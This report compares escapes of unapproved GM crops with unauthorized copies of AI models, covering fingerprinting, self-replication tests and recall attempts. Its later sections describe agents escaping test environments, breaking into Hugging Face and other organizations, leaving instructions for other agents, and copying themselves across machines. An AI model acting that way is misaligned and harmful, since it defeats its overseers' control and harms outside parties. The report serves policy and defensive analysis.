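As with LL601, the contamination was in the breeders' own seed. Young and colleagues tested 27 samples of the seed stock that growers multiply to produce the university's varieties. They found FP967 in two varieties and a faint trace in a third. Commercial laboratories also found it in varieties that the team had recorded as negative. The team had tested subsamples of about 950 seeds, while the commercial laboratories had used about 10,000. Judging by the table, that seems enough to explain the different results.

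The team also tested breeding lines, from which future varieties could come. It tested about 11,000 in 2010 and 16,000 in 2011, and none was positive. It used only two seeds per line in the first year and ten in the second, but a line bred from a modified plant would normally carry the insert in a large share of its seeds.

The Flax Council of Canada's *Rebooting Canada's Flax Industry* argued that contamination would never reach zero unless the whole industry started again from clean seed. Breeders therefore rebuilt popular varieties from reserve stocks without the insert, aiming to have them ready for planting in 2014. If they kept to that timetable, the fortyfold drop in contamination came before most farmers could plant the new seed. Most of the drop must therefore have come from testing, emptying old grain from bins and buying fresh seed.

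European buyers were slower to return. Europe took 80 percent of Canada's flax before 2009 but only 20 percent in 2011. Eric Fridfinnson, a growers' leader, told the Manitoba Co-operator that Canadian flax was still shut out of the European food market and went mainly to feed and industrial buyers. From 2014, Canada and the EU could agree to end the protocol if nobody had reported a new case of contamination. They were still updating it in March 2018, more than eight years after it began.

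### Wheat in an Oregon field

In 2013 an Oregon farmer sprayed weedkiller on wheat in his field, and the wheat survived. He sent a sample to Oregon State University, whose tests led to its identification as a wheat that Monsanto had modified to resist weedkiller. Lundquist (2015), in *Unapproved Genetically Modified Corn*, recounts that Monsanto had run 100 trials of the wheat in 16 states between 1998 and 2005. The wheat never went on sale because foreign buyers did not want modified wheat.

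Japan and South Korea barred American wheat while they waited for test results. USDA found no sign that the modified wheat had entered commercial supplies, and trade resumed within months. Monsanto settled with wheat farmers in 2014 for about $2.4 million, far less than the rice settlement.

Investigators never established how the wheat got into the Oregon field. It appeared eight years after the last trial, and similar plants later turned up in Montana and Washington State. USDA had no lead comparable to the one it had for LL601, a research station where the modified rice and the contaminated variety had grown side by side.

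The discovery also depended on luck. The farmer noticed the wheat only because he happened to use a weedkiller it could survive. If the added gene had changed the flour's protein instead, the plants would have died with the weeds and nobody would have tested them.

Lundquist argued that USDA should require developers to assess the risk of each trial and submit a containment plan, should map the trials, and should penalize escapes. A penalty for the escape itself would have let USDA act in the LL601 case, even though it could not show that any breach of its rules had caused the contamination.

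### A maize that was legal at home

Syngenta's MIR162 maize entered the food trade from commercial fields, not from a trial. USDA cleared it in 2010, and American farmers began planting it the next year, while Syngenta's application in China was still pending. It then mixed with other maize, as StarLink had. In November 2013 China started rejecting American cargoes that contained traces of MIR162, and it did not approve the maize until December 2014.

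Farmers who had never bought the seed sued Syngenta over the fall in maize prices. The company argued that it had sold a lawful product and that a record harvest had pushed prices down. In 2016 a federal judge in Kansas let the farmers sue as a class, which Judge Perry had refused to allow in the rice cases. A jury awarded Kansas farmers $217.7 million in 2017, and Syngenta then settled the American claims for $1.51 billion.

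That is twice the $750 million that Bayer offered rice farmers, even though US regulators had cleared MIR162 before anyone sold it. The size of the maize market explains much of the difference. The amount had little to do with danger, since China approved MIR162 about a year after it began turning ships away.

### What surveys and registers can show

German food inspectors were still finding FP967 years after the Canadian clean-up. Waiblinger, Eichner and colleagues (2023), in *GMO analysis results from official food control laboratories in Germany*, report on 15,145 food samples from 2017 to 2021. Of these, 43 contained DNA from modified plants that the EU had not authorized:

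| Food | Samples tested | Unauthorized DNA found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papaya | 1,015 | 37 | 3.6% |
| Linseed (flax) | 678 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Rice | 2,746 | 2 | 0.07% |

All four linseed samples contained FP967, about two decades after Canada deregistered it. This is good evidence that the event had survived, but four positives are too few to show a trend, and the results do not identify where the linseed grew. It is also unclear how well the samples represent German food as a whole.

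The rice results are even less certain. One sample of rice noodles most probably contained Kefeng 6, an experimental Chinese rice. The other sample, a gluten-free pasta, contained *bar*, a gene for the same weedkiller tolerance as LL601, but the laboratory could not determine which event it came from. Neither result proves that LL601 was still in circulation.

The GM Contamination Register, a database set up by Greenpeace and the campaign group GeneWatch UK, lists 396 incidents in 63 countries from 1997 to 2013. About a third involved rice, although no country was growing modified rice commercially.

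The register shows that escapes recur and which crops are involved, but it cannot be used to measure how common they are, because it contains only cases that somebody tested for and made public. A country that tests a lot of food will have more entries than one that tests none. One entry may cover a few packets of noodles or a contaminated national seed supply, so the number of entries is a poor measure of the amount of grain involved or the cost.

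### Looking for an event nobody has reported

An event-specific test finds only the event it targets. To look for others, laboratories first screen for pieces of DNA that developers have used in many crops. Two of the most common are the 35S promoter, a stretch of virus DNA that switches a gene on, and the *nos* terminator, a stretch of bacterial DNA that marks where the gene ends. If either is present, the sample probably contains some modified plant.

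The laboratory then tests for the approved events that carry those pieces. If it finds one, that approved event can explain the screening result. If it finds none, it runs a construct-specific test, which looks for a less common combination, such as the junction between a particular promoter and a particular gene. This test can show what kind of insert is present, but it cannot distinguish between two events made with the same insert.

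In the German papaya tests, laboratories identified the event in 4 of the 37 positive samples and had only construct-specific evidence for the rest. A test for the 35S promoter can also give a false positive, because the promoter comes from a virus that infects cabbages and rapeseed.

Subtracting approved events works best when few are approved. The EU had authorized no modified papaya, flax or rice, so any confirmed positive in those crops was unlawful. For maize it had authorized 41 events and combinations by December 2022. If a maize cargo contains an approved event with both the 35S promoter and the *nos* terminator, an unapproved event with the same two pieces would add nothing new to the screening result. The German laboratories found unauthorized events only in papaya, flax and rice. The escapes may have been confined to those crops, but screening is also most likely to reveal them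 there.

Sequencing can identify an unknown insert, though it takes work. European officials first relied on a construct-specific test for FP967 flax, which Delobel, Foti and colleagues checked in *Report on the Verification of the Performance of a Construct-specific Assay* (2009). Young and colleagues later located the junction between the insert and the plant's own DNA, as the makers of the Bt10 test had done in maize, and used it to design an event-specific test. They also sequenced the plant's whole genome, compared the fragments with the published flax genome and examined those that did not match.

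The insert turned out to contain a second copy of part of itself, including the sequence that the older, construct-specific test detects. This may be why that test remained more sensitive than the new one. The new test could detect one modified seed in about 5,000, so it was not sensitive enough for bulk shipments that had to pass at one in 10,000.

Young's team worked with pure FP967 plants. In a food sample with 0.01 percent modified flax, only about one DNA fragment in 10,000 would come from a modified seed, and very few of those would come from the insert.

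### Why edited crops defeat the method

Gene editing can change a plant's own DNA at a chosen place without leaving any foreign DNA behind. A breeder might disable a gene by deleting a few of its letters. The finished plant has no viral promoter or bacterial terminator, so screening for those sequences finds nothing.

If the developer discloses the edit, a laboratory can design a PCR test for the altered sequence. But the same change may also arise by natural mutation or ordinary breeding, and the test would not show how it arose. Europe's network of official laboratories reached this conclusion in 2023, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation on plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their products* (2026) cites it as a reason for new rules. Sequencing the plant's whole genome would not help much if nobody knew what to look for, because varieties of the same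 crop already differ at a great many places.

### American rules after LL601

In 2008 Congress told USDA to act on the lessons of the rice case, and GAO urged the three agencies to share more information and to plan how they would monitor modified crops after approval. USDA proposed new rules that October but withdrew the proposal in 2015.

The rule that USDA finally adopted in May 2020 exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could also produce, and it focused on a plant's traits rather than how the plant was made. At least 99 plants had received exemptions by the time a federal court in California struck the rule down in December 2024, according to ISAAA's *US Court Overturns USDA Ruling on Genetically Engineered Plants* (2024). The court found "significant errors" in how USDA had justified the exemptions and left its power over noxious weeds out of the rule.

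The plaintiffs also argued that USDA had disregarded Congress's 2008 instructions, but the court rejected that argument, as National Law Review's *District Court Grants Summary Judgment in Part to Plaintiffs* reports. The decision was not retroactive, so crops that USDA had already reviewed under the 2020 rule did not need another review, according to ASPB's *Policy Update*.

The ruling brought back notifications, the lighter procedure under which the developer of LL601 had run its trials. APHIS began accepting them again on 7 February 2025. In this respect, American oversight of field trials, the source of both LL601 and the Oregon wheat, was closer in 2026 to what it had been in 2001 than in 2021.

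USDA is still deciding how to regulate engineered organisms. In May 2026 it asked for public comment on whether its rules should continue to treat them differently from conventional ones, how it should oversee field trials, and the effects on trade, according to National Law Review's *USDA Seeks Input on Future Biotechnology Regulation* (2026).

### European rules for traces and for edited plants

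The main international change came in 2008, when the Codex Alimentarius Commission, the UN's food standards body, adopted a guideline on how an importing country can assess the safety of traces of a crop that another country has approved. The guideline does not require any country to accept those traces.

In 2011 the EU made a narrow exception for animal feed, but not for food. Feed may now contain up to 0.1 percent of an unapproved event if another country has approved it and an EU application has been pending for more than three months. The exception also covers some events whose EU approval has expired. Regulators chose 0.1 percent because it is about the lowest share that laboratories can measure consistently.

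Developers can also ask the EU to approve an event only for trace presence, up to 0.9 percent of an ingredient. The guidance by Naegeli and colleagues is for crops that developers never meant to sell in Europe. It drops the usual 90-day rodent feeding study but still requires a full description of the insertion. However, a developer that has abandoned a crop has little reason to apply.

| What a test finds in the EU | Rule in late 2026 |
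|---|---|
| Approved event, food or feed | Lawful; no label needed up to 0.9% if the trace is unavoidable |
| Unapproved event covered by the 2011 exception, feed | Lawful up to 0.1% |
| Unapproved event, food | Unlawful at any level |
| Edited plant without EU approval | Unlawful at any level until the new law applies |

The new law covers plants whose developers edited existing DNA or added DNA only from plants that breeders could have used in conventional breeding. According to the European Commission, it entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. StarLink, LL601 and FP967 all contain genes from bacteria or other species that breeders could not have used, so the old rules would still govern them.

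The law divides edited plants into two categories. Category 1 covers plants that could also have arisen naturally or through conventional breeding. Once an authority has confirmed this, the plant and its conventionally bred descendants are exempt from the rules on modified crops. Plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce a known insecticide cannot qualify for category 1. All edited plants outside category 1 belong to category 2 and still need a risk assessment and approval.

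For category 1, the law relies on records instead of tests. Each plant gets an identification number and an entry in a public database, and sellers must label its seed. Food made from the plant needs no label. Organic farmers may not use these plants, but an unavoidable trace of them does not count as a breach.

Applicants must normally supply a method for identifying a category 2 plant, but for some of these plants no such method can exist. In those cases, the law says applicants may ask for adapted requirements. The European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules the detailed rules on these adaptations for early 2028.

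### Thresholds or zero tolerance

The case of FP967 flax is the best argument for a threshold. The average contamination was 0.004 percent, 25 times lower than the 0.1 percent that Europe now allows in some feed, and Canada had already cleared the flax for food. Farmers still lost a third of the price and most of their largest market. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* points out that buyers of ordinary seed accept 0.25 percent weed seed and 0.25 percent seed of other varieties. It also argues that zero tolerance becomes more expensive as tests improve. The flax protocol supports this, because silos could still fail the test after contamination had fallen to one seed in a million.

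The review also cites a 2006 World Trade Organization ruling against the EU. That ruling is weaker support, because the dispute was about delays in approving crops rather than limits on traces of unapproved ones.

LL601 is the best argument against a threshold. The rice in shops contained an estimated 0.03 to 0.05 percent modified grains. If France had allowed 0.1 percent, Riceland's customer would have had no legal reason to complain in 2006, and growers might have kept multiplying contaminated Cheniere seed for years. No authority had assessed LL601 by then. LL601 appears to have been harmless, but a small amount is not reassuring when nobody knows what amount is safe, as EPA's advisers found with StarLink. A general allowance would also give developers less reason to contain their trials.

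These cases suggest separating the duty to report a trace from the decision to stop a shipment. A rule could require companies to report any unapproved event, however little they found, so that investigators could trace it to the seed. It could also let importers accept small amounts if a competent authority had already assessed the event. Under that rule, flax with traces of FP967 would have kept its market and rice with traces of LL601 would not, but companies would have had to report both.

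The difficulty is agreeing on whose assessment counts. Europe did not accept Canada's assessment of FP967, and even its simplified procedure for traces requires a European assessment. None of this would help with an edited plant that no test can distinguish from other plants. An inspector could not enforce a limit of zero, or of 1 percent, and would have to rely on the seed label and the seller's records.

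## Finding unauthorized copies of an AI system

An unauthorized AI copy is a copy of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, that exists without permission from whoever is entitled to give it, even if no one is running it. Such a copy should be easier to identify than an edited plant, because the developer still has the original and can compare the two number by number, but finding a suspected copy to compare is harder.

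The crop cases suggest that a test has to exist before an escape, that it has to tell nearly identical versions apart, and that outsiders often notice an escape first. Applying these lessons to AI is an inference, not a finding of AI research.

### Stolen, leaked, relabelled and self-copied models

Public evidence of outright theft is thin. Researchers test methods for tracing stolen models on openly available ones, and *EverTracer* (2025) used four. In July 2026 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of "IP theft" when he said the government was looking into Chinese AI companies, according to The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Models Going Rogue Fuels Debate on Cybersecurity*. He was referring to distillation, in which a company trains its own model on another model's answers. Distillation copies behaviour rather than weights, so a distilled model is not an unauthorized copy in the sense used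 here. Experts disagree about how much the Chinese companies relied on it.

Leaks and relabelled models are better documented. In March 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA spread over file-sharing networks, although Meta had offered them only to approved researchers. *FNF* (2026), a paper on detecting copied models, reports that some developers ignore licence terms, make small changes to somebody else's weights and claim to have trained the model from scratch. Such accusations are hard to settle. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and concluded that Pangu was derived from Qwen, which Huawei denied.

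A model might also copy itself to another computer without permission. The published examples all come from tests.

### Tests of self-replication

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses a set of exercises called RepliBench to test whether models could copy themselves. The exercises cover four stages, which are obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of the model's weights, installing them on another computer, and keeping the copy running there. Tasks include buying server time from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. Models attempt the tasks in a sealed environment, and AISI simulates outside services such as payment processors where it can.

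Because AISI tests the stages separately, it does not claim that a model that passes every task could carry out the whole sequence. But a model that cannot do all the tasks probably cannot replicate on its own.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 tests. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60 percent. The strongest models were best at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to install themselves elsewhere and stay there. AISI concluded that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", and it had no evidence of a model spontaneously trying to replicate. AISI does not seem to have published newer figures, although models improved a great deal over the following year.

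A success rate of 60 percent on separate tasks overstates the chance of completing the sequence. If a model had a 60 percent chance at each of four stages, it would get through all four about 13 percent of the time (0.6^4). But if it could make ten independent attempts, it would succeed at least once about 75 percent of the time. In practice, much would depend on whether anyone noticed the failures.

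In a study published in May 2026, Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, told models to break into another computer and copy themselves to it. The success rate of leading models had risen from 6 to 81 percent in a year, according to The Decoder. In one run, the open model Qwen 3.6 copied itself from the United States to Canada, Finland and India, taking about 50 minutes each time. But Palisade had deliberately put weaknesses in the target computers. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and knew of no case outside a laboratory.

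Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, studied small models on cheap devices such as television boxes. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, report that models with up to 30 billion weights could complete many of the steps of self-replication but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole sequence. It reached all eight machines in a simulated network in four of five trials, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at the same rate.

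Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's software had started the models, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He was right that the tests do not show that the models could spread through defended networks. But Zhou and Freeman described their tests as simplified, and their main concern was household devices, many of which are poorly protected.

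### A test before the escape

Officials had no test ready for StarLink or Bt10, and they needed the developer's help to find out what to look for.

The AI counterpart of such a test is a model fingerprint, a feature of a model's weights or answers that lets an investigator recognize a copy or descendant of the model. Most descendants come from fine-tuning, further training that adapts a finished model to a particular purpose. Most of the parent's weights change fairly little during fine-tuning, so much of their original pattern survives.

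If investigators have the suspected copy's file, they can examine its weights directly. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* compares how certain weights are distributed in each model. The resulting curves for Llama-3.1-70B and Nvidia's fine-tuned version were almost identical. The method works less well on small models because they have fewer weights to compare.

Investigators with the file can also run the suspect model and record its internal activity. *AttnDiff* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a model pairs of prompts that differ by only a few words but conflict in meaning. It records how the model's attention, the mechanism that controls how much each word influences the others, shifts between the two prompts, then compares those shifts with the original model's. *FNF* also relies on internal activity and can recognize a copy even after someone has changed the model's architecture.

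Investigators who can only query a suspect model have to rely on its answers. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and fine-tuning often leaves those probabilities close to the parent model's. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) therefore samples answers from the suspect and a possible parent and checks whether their word choices are similar. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) uses prompts designed to make the original model more likely to produce one particular word than another. Models derived from the original tend to keep this pattern, while there is no reason to expect it in an unrelated model.

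The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) relies on the order of a model's training texts. Models tend to memorize texts from late in training better than earlier ones. If the developer shuffled the texts at random, an unrelated model should show no trace of that order.

| Test | What the investigator needs | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The suspect's internal activity | Similarity above 0.98 for descendants, below 0.22 for unrelated models |
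| *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* | The suspect's answers | High detection rate and near-zero false positives, with 5 originals and about 700 suspects |
| *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* | The suspect's responses and the owner's record of training order | An exact probability of a false match for each comparison |

A threshold would fit easily between 0.98 and 0.22, but the gap doesn't measure how often the test would be wrong. Even a near-zero false positive rate may produce too many false alarms in a broad search. If all 700 suspects had been unrelated to the originals and the test had flagged none of them, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4 percent, which would mean 4,000 false alarms on a site with a million models. Testing for StarLink maize had the same problem once the maize became rare.

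Exact probabilities help investigators limit false alarms when they search many models. Suppose an investigator accepts a match only if an unrelated model would produce one at least as strong less than once in 100 million comparisons. A search of a million unrelated models would then have less than a 1 percent chance of producing any false alarm.

An AI company can often design a test after the escape if it has kept the original weights. Some tests need earlier preparation, however. A test based on training order requires a record of that order. *EverTracer* plants a fingerprint by training the model on a chosen set of texts, so the owner can later check whether a suspect model shows signs of having been trained on them. Planted marks may not last, though. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* notes that fine-tuning often destroys watermarks, which developers add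 to recognize a model's output.

An outside agency would still depend on the developer, as USDA did when it suspected that a trial crop had escaped. *Stemma* (2026), another test based on answers, requires the scores that the original model gives to possible next words, which normally only the owner can supply if the model is closed. The test also assumes that nobody has altered the suspect model to evade it, though a thief might well do so. Regulators could collect fingerprints of AI models before any went missing, much as EPA came to require detection methods for pesticidal crops.

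### Telling a copy from its relatives

Strip tests could not distinguish Bt10 from Bt11 because both made the same proteins. Model fingerprints have a similar limitation by design. *Stemma* counts two models as related if they are the same model or if one derives from the other. To recognize a model after fine-tuning, a test has to ignore most of the changes that fine-tuning makes, so it is poor at separating an original from its descendants.

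If a company has never released a model's weights, finding them on a stranger's computer is strong evidence of an unauthorized copy. Similarly, European laboratories could treat any genetic modification they found in papaya, flax or rice as evidence of an unapproved crop, because no modified variety was lawful. But an open model may have thousands of lawful descendants, so a match proves only that a model derives from it, and investigators still have to find out whether the user followed the licence.

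Even with a closed model, a match based on answers alone can mislead. A website may give the same answers without holding any weights because it passes its customers' questions to the developer's own service. A distilled model may also answer much like the model it learned from, even though its weights are different, just as two different events can make the same protein in a crop.

The same AI weights can be lawful on one computer and unlawful on another, so identifying an exact copy does not show whether it is authorized. StarLink corn is a closer parallel than Bt10, which was unapproved wherever it grew. StarLink was lawful as animal feed but not as human food, so no laboratory test could determine whether a given kernel was lawful. Inspectors had to know where the grain was and how it would be used.

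A company that shares its weights with several partners could partly solve this problem by planting a different set of texts in each copy as a fingerprint. The company could then tell which partner a leaked copy came from.

### Who notices first

Outsiders found most of the crop releases on GAO's list. The closest evidence for AI comes from several incidents in 2026 in which models got into other organizations' systems or acted against outsiders during tests. These incidents were break-ins and attempted attacks rather than escaped copies, so they show only how quickly a model's operators notice that it has exceeded its limits.

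In July 2026 OpenAI models got out of a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts and distributes AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's automatic systems detected the attack and eventually stopped it, according to Lupa.cz's *AI agenti OpenAI "utekli" z testovacího prostředí a hackli službu Hugging Face*. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's alert, OpenAI found that its own models were probably responsible. It admitted responsibility on 21 July, the week after Hugging Face warned the public, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*.

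Other disclosures followed OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported that a review of the company's security test records had found that Claude models had broken into three organizations. The review covered about 141,000 transcripts in which the company thought Claude could have reached the internet, but it missed some. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside evaluator, Anthropic found the missing ones and a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and disclosed the fourth case in September.

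AISI detected its own incident on 28 July, when its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. The team contained the problem within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI had run a security challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. The activity had begun on 25 July, as Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* reported. One agent left public instructions that other agents later found and followed, so its activity could continue without anyone copying its weights. A fingerprint search would not have found those instructions.

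| Incident | From start to discovery by those responsible | From discovery to public notice |
|---|---|---|
| StarLink maize | Up to 15 months | 9 months |
| Bt10 maize | At least 34 months | 97 days |
| LL601 rice | Over 4 years | 18 days |
| OpenAI, break-in at Hugging Face | 9 days | 1 day |
| Anthropic, fourth break-in | About 7 months | At most 6 weeks |
| AISI, security challenge | 3 days | 7 days |

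The AI organizations were generally much quicker, but they had the advantage of running the models on systems that kept records. Anthropic could search its records back to January, whereas nobody had kept Cheniere seed from 1999 to 2002. If a copy ran on someone else's computer, its developer would have no transcripts to search. Anthropic's first review was also limited in the same way as an event-specific test, because it could find a problem only where the company had thought to look.

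Hugging Face also had good monitoring when it was attacked. A copy that attacked nobody might go unnoticed for years, as the modified wheat in Oregon could have if the farmer had used a different weedkiller.

A self-copying model would leave less time to respond than a crop. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of copies of such a model on cheap devices to double over days. If the number doubled every three days, it would grow 80-fold in 19 days, as much as the rice in the earlier example multiplied in a season. One copy would become 64 in the 18 days that USDA took to announce LL601.

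### Elevators, data centres and home computers

The biggest difference between grain and AI is that inspectors know where to look for grain. Most American maize sold for food had to pass through elevators and mills, where workers could test it. A copied model may run on a private computer whose owner wants to conceal it. Every fingerprint test requires either the model's file or a way to question the model, and inspectors have neither for a hidden copy.

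The largest models need a data centre, which is comparable to a grain elevator in the crop trade. Some may have more than 5 trillion weights, according to Nolan. At one byte per weight, storing 5 trillion weights takes 5,000 gigabytes, which would fill 25 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each before the model runs. Few people own such equipment, so a thief would probably have to rent it from a cloud provider.

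A cloud provider knows who is paying and how many chips they are using, but it cannot identify the model from this alone. To run a fingerprint test, the provider would need access to the customer's files or permission to send the model questions, and lawful customers would have good reasons to object. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* acknowledges that commercial services may limit the number of questions or the detail of the answers, which makes the test less reliable. A government or large company with its own data centre would not need a cloud provider.

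Model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face are similar to grain elevators in that they store the goods themselves, in this case model weights. They could therefore compare every upload with a library of fingerprints. This would work best for leaked or relabelled models, which people upload because they want others to use them. It would miss files that people pass to each other directly, as they did with LLaMA.

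Checking uploads would not require a ban on open models, and such a ban would hurt defenders too. When Hugging Face investigated the July break-in, safeguards on closed models misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The company used open models instead, including GLM-5.2, which later completed Anthropic's replication test.

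Copies may also be visible in transit. O'Reilly pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for each new machine would be very conspicuous, as did experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Even a small self-copying model would have to send several gigabytes to each newly infected device, according to TechRadar's *AI model 'self-replication' is only months away, Anthropic says*. These large transfers make a model easier to spot than a StarLink kernel, which looked like any other maize. But someone has to monitor the network to notice them, and few households check what their television box downloads.

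Border checks are less useful for finding AI copies than they were for finding unapproved grain. Europe could hold American feed at the dock until someone produced a laboratory report, but there is no equivalent checkpoint for data. Palisade's test model left working copies in three foreign countries, each with its own laws on who may search a computer.

Most of these checks miss small models. Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion weights on 15 television boxes that cost about $825 in total, though it ran slowly. Inspecting data centres would therefore be most useful for finding copies of the largest models. As smaller models catch up, abilities that once required a data centre will become available on equipment that nobody inspects.

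## Removing AI copies and paying for the damage

Investigators who find a copied model on a household device still have to remove it and any other copies. The StarLink clean-up is a poor guide to that job because it never removed every kernel. Mills stopped testing once people were eating a negligible amount of StarLink, and people and animals ate most of the old grain. Running a model, by contrast, does not use it up. The file lasts as long as somebody keeps it, and anyone who has one copy can make any number of new ones.

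A clean-up therefore has to remove every copy, or keep removing copies faster than new ones appear. The calculations below illustrate both goals with invented numbers, because no self-copying model is known to have spread outside a test.

### Two targets for a clean-up

Suppose 100 copies exist and investigators have an independent 99 percent chance of finding each one. They would find all 100 only about 37 percent of the time (0.99^100). With 1,000 copies, they would almost never find them all.

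A second, equally good search would raise the chance of clearing all 100 copies to 99 percent if it were independent of the first. Two searches are rarely independent, though, because both can miss a copy for the same reason, such as when it is on an unplugged drive.

The alternative is to keep the number of copies falling. If the number multiplies by *g* between searches and each search removes a share *c*, it falls only when *g*(1 − *c*) is less than 1, which means *c* must be greater than 1 − 1/*g*. If copies double between searches, each search has to remove more than half of them. StarLink grain was easier to reduce because, by EPA's estimate, only 13.4 percent of a year's maize was still in storage a year later. Its *g* was about 0.134, so the amount fell even without removal.

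The time between searches matters a great deal. The table assumes that copies double every three days.

| Time between searches | Growth between searches (*g*) | Share each search must remove to stop growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.26 | 21% |
| 3 days | 2 | 50% |
| 1 week | 5 | 80% |
| 2 weeks | 25 | 96% |
| 30 days | 1,024 | 99.9% |

Frequent searches that miss many copies can therefore work better than thorough searches done rarely. A daily search that removes 30 percent of copies would reduce 1,000 copies to about one in 55 days. With a monthly search that removes 99 percent, the number of copies would still grow tenfold each month.

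The formula treats all copies alike, which is too optimistic. Investigators find the easiest copies first, so the share they remove is likely to drop as the search goes on. But copying also slows down when a model runs out of poorly protected machines.

### What happened when companies tried to recall weights

In the rice case, the most effective step was to withdraw the contaminated seed. The closest equivalent in AI is to cut off access to the original weights and to the sites that host copies, which Meta tried in 2023.

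On 24 February that year, Meta offered LLaMA to researchers who asked for it and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, a link to the whole package appeared on the message board 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers send pieces of a file directly to each other, so Meta could not stop the sharing by closing one website. Users also put the model on the code-sharing site GitHub and on Hugging Face.

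Meta sent takedown requests. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that at least one user's GitHub page went offline and that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned people not to upload the weights. The best record of a request is Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email*, dated 20 March 2023, in which a contractor asked GitHub to remove a repository (a project's folder of files) called llama-dl. The contractor had looked at some of its forks, which are versions made by other users, and believed that all or most of them also infringed Meta's rights. GitHub applied the notice to the entire network of 403 repositories.

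The notice covered pages that helped people download the weights as well as pages that hosted them, so the 403 repositories were not 403 copies of the model. The name llama-dl, for example, suggests a downloading tool. Removing that repository would not have affected anyone who already had the files. The legal basis was also uncertain, because copyright protects human expression and it is debatable whether numbers produced by training software qualify.

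Microsoft acted much faster with WizardLM 2 in April 2024. It deleted the model a few hours after release because the researchers had missed a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded it, and they re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* concluded that nobody could effectively remove it from the internet, which is probably right as long as some of those people want to keep it. Their copies may well have been lawful, because Microsoft had presented the model as open source, but the case is still good evidence that a recall can fail within hours.

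Withdrawing seed worked better for rice because milled rice cannot grow. Any complete copy of an AI model's weights, like foundation seed, can be used to produce more.

Takedowns can still slow the copying by making a model harder to find, which deters people who would have downloaded it out of curiosity. If takedowns reduced *g* from 2 to 1.2, investigators would need to remove only 17 percent of copies in each round instead of 50 percent.

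### Buying copies back, permitting them or requiring certificates

Aventis could buy back StarLink corn because a farmer who handed over a bushel no longer had it. Someone who sells back a stolen model may have copied the file first, and showing an empty disk would not prove that no copy remains on another disk. Paying for each copy would also encourage people to make more.

Payment might work better for the largest models, which need expensive machines to run. An owner could buy the machines along with the files, although the seller might still keep the weights on ordinary drives. The owner could also hold back most of the money for several years and cancel that payment if a copy with the seller's fingerprint turned up. This would work only if the owner had given each authorized partner a differently marked copy.

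StarLink maize was diverted to feed yards and ethanol plants, where it was still lawful. Similarly, an owner could license an unauthorized copy of its model for a limited purpose, such as research. This could settle a dispute over a relabelled commercial model. It would be a poor remedy for a model that is dangerous in the wrong hands, because the licensed copy, unlike the maize, would not be used up and would remain available for other uses.

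A cloud provider or hosting site could also refuse a model until its owner produced a certificate, like Europe's for Bt10, showing that the model matched no fingerprint on a list of missing models. The certificate would cover only missing models whose developers had supplied fingerprints, and people who ran a copy on their own computers would never need one. Like takedowns, certificates would mainly make copying less convenient.

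Governments have shown more interest in shutting models down. In September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked state agencies how to require a "kill switch" for emergencies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). A switch could stop a model on machines its developer controls, but it would do little about a stolen copy, because whoever holds the weights can run them with software that has no switch.

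Even on its own machines, a developer can detect a problem without stopping it right away. California alleges that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the state's complaint, as summarized in International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training continued for another two hours until human reviewers stepped in. If the complaint is accurate, an automatic shutdown would have helped more than a faster alarm.

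### Who has to report a lost model

Syngenta and US agencies did not tell the public about Bt10 for 97 days. Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but their rules differ on whether a missing model counts as one.

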